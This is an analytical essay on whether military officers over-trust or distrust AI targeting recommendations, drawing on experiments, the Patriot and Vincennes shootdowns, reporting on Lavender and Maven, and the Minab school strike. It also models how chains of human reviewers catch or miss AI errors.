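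The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a plan to have participants assess intelligence on a target that came from either AI or human analysts. With this central comparison, the researchers wanted to learn whether people would defer more to AI because it seems objective, or less because they worry about its limits and about who would be held responsible for a mistake.

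Participants deferred less. In Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the result is that people approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When participants got more detailed information, the gap between the groups disappeared. (The abstract puts it more cautiously and reports only that features explaining the AI's output reduced the aversion.)

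This is good evidence against the idea that military personnel simply trust a machine more than a person. It involves far more people than the cadet study, and they serve in a military well known for using such systems. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, so it is hard to know how much the aversion would matter in practice.

Software can have a large influence on officers even if they approve its proposals much less often than a human analyst's. Suppose officers approve 60% of strikes when an analyst proposes them and 50% of the same strikes when software does. This is algorithm aversion, at least if the two sources are equally accurate. If officers would have ordered only 5% of these strikes with no proposal from anyone, the software raises the strike rate by 45 percentage points and causes most of the strikes they approve.

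Such a gap also doesn't show that officers catch mistakes. Suppose that ten of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, and officers approve right and wrong ones at the same rate. With the human analyst, they order 54 correct strikes and six wrong ones, compared with 45 and five with the software. Their aversion has prevented one wrong strike and nine correct ones, and a tenth of the strikes are still wrong. To find out whether officers can tell good recommendations from bad, researchers have to include some they know to be wrong and compare how often officers approve good and bad ones, as the airplane experiments did.

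The effect of more detailed information is also hard to interpret, because a gap between two groups can close when people approve more of the AI's recommended targets or fewer of the human's. In the first case, the change is an improvement only if the details help people pick out the right targets. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging, but the dermatology physicians gave up right answers mostly when a citation seemed to support the model, and Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust. An officer who reads that a truck matches three earlier sightings of a launcher has more information, but if all three sightings came from the same faulty vision model, the added detail only increases the officer's confidence in a mistaken identification.

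### Why the results differ

Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have repeated the assumption of automation bias until it became almost conventional wisdom, with little evidence from targeting and little attention to research on algorithm aversion. The criticism is fair regarding evidence from serving personnel, but the older simulations found that wrong advice made people less accurate at military tasks, and even the cadets sometimes gave up an answer they could have verified. Shereshevsky stresses that his is one study with clear limitations, and that researchers should look for the conditions under which automation bias and algorithm aversion each appear.

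The results conflict partly because the studies used different measures. Rovira and colleagues measured how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, Kahn and colleagues measured how often people abandoned their own answer, and the Israeli researchers measured how approval differed between two sources. Two of these results could be true of the same officer, who could lose 19 points of accuracy because of wrong advice and still prefer advice from a human.

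The conditions also differed. Rovira's participants had a second task, which matters if busy people give less attention to an aid that usually works. The cadets had only a few seconds for each airplane but no other task. Someone who reads about a single strike in a survey can give it their full attention, and will probably think harder about it than an officer near the end of a shift who has already seen 200 nominations. Kahn and colleagues note that the US used Maven in its war with Iran to help attack thousands of targets in a short time, a pace that no survey reproduces.

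Half of the recommendations in the airplane task were wrong, so the task, like the medical and teaching experiments, may understate how often officers would follow a mistake by a system they have come to rely on. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Rovira and colleagues' result is consistent with this.

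Higher stakes probably have the opposite effect, making people less willing to rely on AI. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on it when many civilians might die, and researchers have found similar caution about algorithms in other high-risk decisions. The cadets earned a little course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of accuracy, so nothing depended on their answers. Real officers might be more careful than either group.

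But this caution depends on what the officer can see. If the software overlooks a clinic beside the truck, the screen shows a strike with little collateral damage, so the officer has no special reason to check. Advice whose stakes are less obvious, such as a resupply order or a unit's position on the shared map, may get even less scrutiny, although none of these experiments tested this.

It also matters whether people can check the AI's answer. In the easy airplane rounds, a careful person could tell that the AI was wrong by comparing the picture with a guide. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking. An officer with a blurred image of a truck under trees often can't verify it either. The 8.3% figure comes from people who had the evidence to catch the mistake, so it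 may be too low for people who don't.

### Reluctant officers and many targets

Military personnel may be averse to AI on each decision and still order far more strikes because of it. Shereshevsky thinks the speed and scale of target production are a more profound risk than automation bias, though his argument is theoretical. The laws of war allow armies to attack lawful military targets but don't require them to attack every one. In the past, armies held back partly because they could not find or process more targets. In his illustration, a human-led process identifies 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day.

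At that pace, the AI system would produce 18,250 targets in a year. Suppose officers approve 90% of the human-generated targets but only 45% of the AI's, because they strongly distrust it. They would order 90 strikes a year from the human-generated targets and about 8,200 from the AI's, if they had the weapons. An experiment that compared approval rates would correctly show that the officers distrusted the software, but it would not measure the roughly 90-fold increase in strikes.

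The rise would measure the software's influence only if the army would otherwise have stayed at 90 strikes. In a bitter urban war, commanders might have assigned more analysts or accepted weaker evidence, and attacked as many targets as their staff could find. Shereshevsky considers it an open question how much less destruction such wars would cause without these systems.

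## What do wartime records show about how people treat AI recommendations?

Wartime records include cases in which people acted on a system's wrong output, and at least one in which they acted against correct output. The records don't show how often either happens. Armies publish the number of targets they hit, and investigators reconstruct a few of the strikes that went badly wrong. Outsiders almost never learn how many recommendations officers rejected, how many of those were mistaken, or what the officers would have ordered without the software.

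### Air defense in 2003 and 1988

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks the threats, and a soldier decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a soldier stops it. The software's reach over the launchers is therefore indirect in semi-automatic mode and direct in automatic mode.

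During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile defense system misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as incoming missiles and shot both down, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a soldier confirmed the attack. In those cases, the soldier made a commission error by accepting a wrong classification that they had the authority to reject.

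The crews had reasons to trust the system. It had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, and critics said the training emphasized "rote drills" over judgment. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a study from the Army's research laboratory, attributes the friendly-fire attacks to misclassified tracks but also credits automatic mode with successes against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both wars. A crew that stopped to question every classification might have let a real missile through. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that a series of human and machine failures had caused the incidents. It criticized the displays, software and operating procedures, so trust was only part of the problem.

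Patriot also has a manual mode, in which a soldier identifies a track from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a friend-or-foe signal. The natural counterfactual is therefore the order the same crew would have given in manual mode with the same radar data. They might well have held their fire, but they would have had very little time and some of the same misleading data.

No one can calculate a following rate from the two lost aircraft either, because when a crew rejected a wrong classification, the aircraft flew on and there was nothing to investigate. Even if soldiers had approved both fatal attacks, the rate would depend on how many other wrong classifications crews rejected during the war. It would be 50% if they rejected two and 2% if they rejected 98.

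The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgment. Several sailors work on identifying each radar track, even when the software can do it automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might well be malfunctioning.

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. By the usual account, the system's data correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending toward them. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, the crew had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

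Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. It is a poor example of algorithm aversion, though, because the crew seem to have misread what the system showed, and there is little sign that they understood it and decided not to believe it. Later analyses put some of the blame on the system's design. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for another aircraft, so a sailor who looked up the old number may have read the wrong altitude.

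Even in this case, Aegis influenced the order. The altitude data did not stop the attack, but without the radar contact on the screen, the crew would have had nothing to fire at. A system's output can prompt an order even when people overlook the part of that output that should have prevented it.

The Army encouraged its crews to trust the output, and they believed it when it was wrong, while the Navy crew disregarded correct output after the Navy had encouraged skepticism. This is consistent with the idea that training and procedure affect which mistake people make. But the comparison covers only three aircraft in two wars, and the crews faced different threats.

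### Lavender and the 37,000 names

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham of Lavender, an Israeli system that lists people instead of vehicles or buildings. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 of them as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases, based on a manual check of several hundred names.

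The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

None of the three widely cited numbers measures how often officers followed Lavender's recommendations. The 10% is Lavender's error rate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, but nobody has published how many of those the officers approved or how many approvals led to a strike. The 20 seconds per name is one officer's recollection. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, so the army would have needed very little labor for the check.

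We can judge the system's influence better from what the officers checked than from how long they took. Checking whether someone is a man will catch a woman the system listed by mistake, but it will pass nearly every man listed by mistake. If the officers checked nothing else, they must have followed close to 100% of the recommendations about wrongly listed men, and spending an hour on each check would not have changed that.

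This testimony differs sharply from the reluctance that Israeli personnel showed in the targeting experiment with a replica system. Both findings can be true, because officers in a war follow the procedure their commanders have approved, whatever they would say they prefer in a survey. But the testimony comes from six people, and the army disputes it.

Another reading of Lavender gives more weight to the thresholds commanders chose than to the haste of the officers below them. Lavender gave people scores, and someone had to decide how high a score made a person a suspected militant. Abraham's sources said the number of names kept changing with this threshold. They also said commanders limited how many civilians a strike could kill, to 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war.

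Suppose a strict threshold produces a list of 20,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and a looser one produces a list of 37,000, 10% of them wrong. If officers approve every name in both cases, their following rate stays at 100%, but the number of wrong names they approve rises from 1,000 to 3,700.

On this reading, some of Lavender's apparent influence was the influence of commanders, who used the software to apply a decision they had already made about how much error to accept. Lavender may have caused most of the strikes on junior militants, compared with having no list at all. But if the comparison is with the same system at a stricter threshold, the difference comes from a human choice, which officers would not have undone by taking more time.

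### The pace of the campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. After the first day, the average was a little over 400 targets a day, both up to 11 March and over the rest of the month.

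The opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes and that Maven supported almost all of them. That share doesn't measure Maven's influence, because "supported" could mean that Maven found the target, ranked it, displayed it on a map or passed the order to the unit that fired.

Sources also disagree about what the language model inside Maven does. The technology site The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Even if Claude did suggest 1,000 targets, this would not mean that officers approved them all, because nobody has shown that they were the same 1,000 targets that were struck.

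Pace alone doesn't show whether anyone checked the targets, though people often treat it as evidence that nobody did. At 1,000 targets a day, the whole force averages one every 86 seconds, but the time available to examine each one depends on how many people are working and when they started.

| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Time available |
|---|---|
| One person at a time, on the day | 86 seconds per target |
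| 100 people in parallel around the clock, one per target | 2.4 hours per target |
| 100 people in parallel around the clock, five per target | 29 minutes per person per target |
| 20 people working eight hours a day for 30 days before the war | 4.8 hours per target |

The last row matters most for the first day of a war. Militaries keep files on fixed sites such as bases and radar stations for years, and planners can approve strikes on them long in advance. Targets that appear during the fighting, such as mobile launchers, leave much less time. Calculating how much time anyone had requires knowing how many of the 1,000 targets were of each kind.

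A reviewer with 2.4 hours may still glance at the screen for 20 seconds and approve the target. Former officials quoted by O'Connor say that the AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the humans may have been unable to keep up. They could be right, but we can't tell from the strike count. To learn how closely people looked, an investigator would need staffing rosters, the time each reviewer spent on each file and, above all, records of what happened to the files that contained mistakes.

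### The school in Minab

One of those files was for a site in Minab, in southern Iran. On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school there. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. US intelligence still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

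Accounts of the investigations agree that outdated data were a main cause of the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but the systems were not connected and the people choosing targets never saw it. According to a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officers are supposed to check the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target against current imagery when the data are old. The check need not have been difficult, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters, as cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

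Press accounts of the strike on the school in Minab disagree about AI's role. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people. The military's AI is mostly for finding unknown or moving targets, according to the article, and the Minab complex was a fixed site that the military had already identified. Six months later, Bloomberg reported findings from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes them as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Its headline is stronger than those findings, in which AI is one of several contributing causes.

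According to a Chinese state television summary of the US reports, carried by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026), some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on a potential target. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying defects in the intelligence. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

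If Maven did recommend the site, the staff followed a wrong recommendation, but it may not have changed what they ordered. The site was already in the military's records as a naval facility, and Iran's navy was a priority of the campaign, so planners might have put it on the target list anyway. In that case, Maven had almost no influence on this strike, even though an approval log would show that the staff followed its recommendation to strike the site, which was a school.

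If the staff skipped the imagery check because they thought Maven would warn them about old data, they made an omission error. Maven may have had a decisive influence even if it recommended nothing. In a headquarters without Maven, someone might have checked a commercial satellite image and seen the brightly painted walls and soccer field that were visible by 2018. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's worry about double-checking applies here. A following rate would leave out this mistake because it counts only wrong recommendations.

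Iran's state-run Press TV, citing CNN, reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. If this is accurate, the commanders overrode correct automated warnings, much as the Vincennes crew acted against correct data. Staff in one command could have relied on Maven for a warning that never came while their commanders dismissed warnings from another system.

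The inquiry's findings could settle some of this, but the public hasn't seen them. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official blamed the delay since then on failures going back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the November midterm elections, and it does not appear to have come out since. EconoTimes describes AI's role as unresolved. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't settle AI's role, because a human would have made the final decision under all of these accounts.

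*TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software now does more of the verification that some staff wrongly thought Maven was already doing. It may well catch the next outdated file, but staff will have a better excuse for skipping their own check, so an error that the software misses could be more likely to go unnoticed.

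### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Investigating one strike can sometimes establish why people acted as they did, while comparing many strikes might show whether AI changed the overall pattern. Namir Shabibi attempted such a comparison for Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, published Shabibi's article as *Maven's dawn*, and The Intercept published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

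Airwars collects reports of alleged US strikes and of the civilians they harmed. Shabibi used these reports to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
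| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes in the later period would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but roughly nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one, so the difference could easily be chance.

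The increase in strikes could mean that Maven found more targets and sped up attacks, as its developers intended, but a change of policy could also explain it. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the requirement that commanders be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported strikes increased dramatically after Trump's directive.

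The comparison is hard to interpret because only nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules, while all of the "after" period did. The second period would probably have had more strikes even if Maven had no effect. Monthly counts would help. If strikes jumped in the spring of 2017 and stayed at that level through 2018, Maven probably had little to do with the increase. A second jump in early 2018 would make a Maven effect more plausible. Comparing the counts with those from a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was absent would be better still.

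Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The article's more careful claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Airwars counts support this claim and weaken the case for saying confidently that Maven protects civilians, as Palantir's spokesperson came close to doing in reply. But the counts are not evidence that Maven increased the harm per strike, and they don't measure how often officers accepted what Maven showed them.

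One strike described in the same article is better evidence of influence than the totals. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

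Barisha is unusual because the record gives some indication of what would have happened without Maven's alert. People watching the area had not seen the vehicle, so there would probably have been no order to attack it at that moment, though someone might have noticed it a minute later as it drove on. The alert correctly detected a vehicle and led to an attack, but it did not recommend one. The commander had to judge whether the vehicle was a threat.

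### What a complete approval log would still leave out

Armies could help by releasing much more than they do. But suppose a headquarters published its entire log for one day, with 1,000 recommended strikes, and officers had approved 950 and rejected 50. Suppose investigators then went to every site and found that 20 of the approved targets were wrong.

The rate at which the officers followed wrong recommendations is still unknown, because nobody has investigated the 50 targets they rejected. If all 50 were sound, the officers followed all 20 of the wrong recommendations they received, or 100%. If all 50 were wrong, they followed 20 out of 70, or 29%. The approval rate is 95% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the officers catch most of the mistakes or none of them.

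Investigating the rejected targets would establish how often officers followed wrong recommendations. Measuring the software's influence would also require knowing what the officers would have ordered without it, which no log contains. If they would have ordered 12 of the 20 wrong strikes anyway, because their own records contained the same outdated file, the software caused only eight.

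## What happens when advice passes through several people?

An analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer normally review a strike nomination before a commander approves it. If each of the three misses 30% of wrong recommendations, and their mistakes are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% get past all of them. If all three rely on the same AI product and it misleads them in the same cases, up to 30% get through, and the targeting officer and the lawyer catch no errors that the analyst missed. A headquarters can't tell from the number of reviewers which figure is closer to its actual rate.

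Most chains are probably in between. Some wrong recommendations look right given everything the reviewers can see, so nobody catches them. In the table, each reviewer misses 30% of wrong recommendations in total, including these, and their mistakes on the rest are independent.

| Wrong recommendations that look right to everyone | Get past one reviewer | Get past two | Get past three |
|---|---|---|---|
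| 0% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 11.6% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Even if only 5% of wrong recommendations look right to everyone, three reviewers let through about two and a half times as many as the independent calculation predicts, and a hundred reviewers would still let through 5%. Having more people review each target also leaves less time for each review. If a cell of 20 people makes 1,000 decisions an hour and three of them review each target, each review can last only 24 seconds on average.

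### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers who read the same outdated file can all make the same mistake, however carefully they read it. AI systems make this more likely when one system does several jobs. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) describes decision-support tools that help to select, identify, prioritize and validate targets. If a system mistakenly nominates a truck as a target and also supplies the evidence for validating it, the validation may just repeat the mistake.

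A shared display can mislead everyone even when the data are right. The file on a building may contain a note that it is now a clinic, but if the note is two clicks away from the screen everyone uses for the review, they may all miss it.

Reviewers also trust one another. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes a 1997 experiment in which people checked a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the earlier checker had been highly reliable, but not if the earlier checker had been less reliable. In a headquarters, the best analyst's work may therefore get the least scrutiny. If that analyst has a good record because the AI is usually right, a lawyer who trusts the analyst is indirectly trusting the AI.

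Hospitals have had trouble keeping checks independent. When two nurses check a dose of medicine, the second is supposed to work out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, they found that only about 1% of the checks were fully independent, even where nurses double-checked more than 90% of the time. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second nurse's check, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

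### Experiments with crews and pairs

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) ran the most direct test of whether a second person catches automation errors, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors*. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews on a simulated flying task like the one in their 1999 study. An automated aid gave six wrong directives and failed to report six events. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the copilot helped watch the gauges and did multiplication problems. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to obey the wrong directives and to miss the unreported events.

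Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, says participants averaged 3.25 commission errors, in which they obeyed a wrong directive, and 1.85 omission errors, each out of six. If crew members had erred independently and either could have stopped the other, crews would have obeyed only about 1.8 wrong directives. With 48 crews, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed an improvement that large, though they could have missed a small one. The two crew members watched the same screen and had other work to do, so they were more like colleagues in a busy targeting cell than reviewers in separate offices.

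Teaching people about automation bias helped more than adding a crew member. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, obeyed 2.6 wrong directives on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unreported events. Neither telling students that they must verify every directive nor adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen made a significant difference.

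People may also try less hard when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, the pairs did no better than individuals.

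If the same loss of effort occurred in the chain of three reviewers, each would catch 52.5% of wrong recommendations instead of 70%. Together they would let through 10.7% even if their mistakes were independent, about four times the original 2.7%. If their mistakes overlapped completely, they would let through 47.5%, compared with 30% for one reviewer who knows that nobody else will check.

Participants who expected individual feedback did not reduce their effort, and their pairs outperformed people working alone. A headquarters could copy this by recording each reviewer's judgment separately and later telling them whether they were right. That would be easier in an exercise than in a war, where nobody may ever learn whether a judgment was right.

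Cymek's 2024 experiments give more reason to think that a second person helps. Participants searched images that resembled mammograms for rare hidden letters. When partners could not see each other's marks, pairs found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for people working alone. This is slightly more than expected if the partners' misses were independent.

In a further experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but were produced by a script. The script marked every letter correctly until the last quarter of the images, then marked none. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first searchers spent 8.9. But in the last quarter, pairs still found 67% of the letters, compared with 36% for people working alone. The script never marked a wrong spot, so the experiment tested whether a colleague finds what someone else missed but didn't test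 whether they reject a wrong label.

Other research is less encouraging about double-checking. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. In medicine, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff did the checks.

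The results may conflict partly because the work differed. Cymek's participants had only one task, and people working alone missed most of the letters, so a partner had plenty left to find. Skitka's crews were busier and shared one display. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that independence explains the different results, but they give a headquarters no reason to assume that a second reviewer helps as much as the first.

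### One approved plan, many orders

Review stops some wrong recommendations, but each one that gets through can affect many units. Suppose a language model drafts an estimate that the enemy will cross a river at the northern bridge, and a commander approves a plan based on it. Lower-level staffs then turn the plan into separate orders for artillery, engineers and fuel trucks. A battery commander may question the battery's assigned position but probably won't see the evidence about the bridge.

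If the plan tasks 40 units and three independent reviewers let through 2.7% of wrong estimates, each wrong estimate sends an average of 1.1 units to the wrong place. A wrong recommendation for a single battery, with one reviewer who misses 30%, affects only 0.3 units on average. The plan does more damage despite far better review. (Neither average subtracts the orders that the staff would have given anyway.)

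### How an AI product can lose its label

The people at a battery who receive an order may not know that it began with an AI system. The United States does label some AI-generated intelligence. In June 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that the agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, puts a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around such products. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth said commanders need this information so they can assess the product and perhaps ask more questions.

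A commander who opens the original product can see from its label where it came from. But if a staff officer copies the coordinates of a suspected launcher into a briefing slide, the label may not be copied with them. A second officer may then summarize the slide as "intelligence reports a launcher." Whitworth described the label on the agency's own products but no rule for briefings made from them, and there is no public count of how often the label is lost.

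The closest public case is the American air strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Weeks after the strikes, a senior US official said that AI had helped to identify the targets, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). This suggests that a command can lose track of AI's role in its own strikes. It does not show that anyone removed a label, because Whitworth announced the labels more than a year after the strikes.

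Losing the label can lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a truck is equally likely to be a launcher or not, and the software is four times as likely to flag a launcher as an ordinary truck. After one flag, the chance that the truck is a launcher is 80%. If an officer sees the flag on the map and again in a briefing, and mistakes the briefing for a separate source, the officer's estimate rises to 94%, even though the briefing added no new evidence.

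Losing the label could also remove some of the caution that people show toward AI. The Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from software, but they could do so only because they knew its source. If the same recommendation reached them in a human analyst's briefing, they might approve it as readily as the analyst's own work.

### What reviewers never see

All of these reviews begin with something the system has put forward. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity" among the achievements of its version of Maven. By drawing attention to some places, the software also affects which places get less attention, even if analysts judge every alert correctly.

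For example, a drone films 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are launchers, and the model flags 100 vehicles, including 15 of the launchers. Three perfect reviewers who look only at the flagged vehicles will reject all 85 false alarms and find 15 launchers. They will miss the other five, and so would a fourth reviewer, but an approval log would show no mistakes.

Without the model, though, the analysts might have had time to look at only 100 vehicles. If they had picked these at random, they would have found about two launchers, so the model's influence here is large and helpful. Software is also not the only filter on what people see. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that complex military systems have increasingly shielded people from large amounts of data, partly by design.

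A list of options can have the same effect later in the process. The software may offer three ways to strike the truck, with different weapons and arrival times. The lawyer finds all three lawful, and the commander picks the one with the least risk to civilians. Both have done their jobs, but the list did not include waiting an hour for a better image. The commander could still have ordered the wait. A headquarters could test how much the list affects commanders' choices by adding "wait" to it in a random half of cases.

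### More nominations and more strikes

If software speeds up the search for targets and reviewers receive a larger number of sound nominations, even perfect reviewers will approve more strikes. Better checking therefore does not reduce this kind of influence.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany developed the argument about the scale of target production together. They fear that armies will attack much closer to the legal maximum without breaking the law, which would erode what they call the principle of restraint in the laws of war. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not claim to have found that AI has increased the number of strikes.

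The argument depends on what was limiting the number of strikes. If a headquarters had spare weapons and too few targets, extra nominations would lead to more strikes. If it was short of aircraft or ammunition, extra nominations would change which targets it attacked but not how many. Commanders may also choose to hold back, though Shereshevsky expects moral and practical restraint to be weaker where the two sides are deeply hostile.

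Shereshevsky and Shany consider responding by changing the legal test rather than the review. The law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes to harm civilians only when the target is especially valuable. A lawyer would then have to stop some strikes that are lawful today. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define, and that the rule could encourage a defender to place its forces among civilians.

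### Who can break the chain

Some people in the chain can still stop a wrong recommendation that everyone before them accepted. A lawyer asks whether the strike would be lawful, which may lead to questions about the building next door that the analyst had no reason to ask. An intelligence officer may have an intercepted call that never went through the vision model. A commander can phone a unit that can see the truck.

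A separate source of this kind helps more than many additional reviewers. If three people rely on the same product and let through 30% of wrong recommendations, adding ten more people with the same screen and the same blind spots will leave the figure at 30%. Adding one person who has a separate source and independently misses 30% lowers it to 9%. This works only if that person can look at the original evidence instead of a summary. Dorsey similarly told The Independent that commanders should have access to the intelligence behind their strikes so that they can question it directly.

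A reviewer who can stop a strike can also reject a good recommendation. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of good recommendations, independently of one another, the headquarters loses about 27% of them. The pairs in Cymek's study likewise raised more false alarms than people working alone. A long chain of reviewers can therefore reduce an AI system's influence without making the headquarters better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

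To show that a lawyer's review limits the AI's influence, a headquarters would need to know how many of the wrong recommendations the analyst passed on the lawyer then stopped. It could measure this in an exercise with seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations inserted on purpose. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting fake threats into X-ray images of bags.

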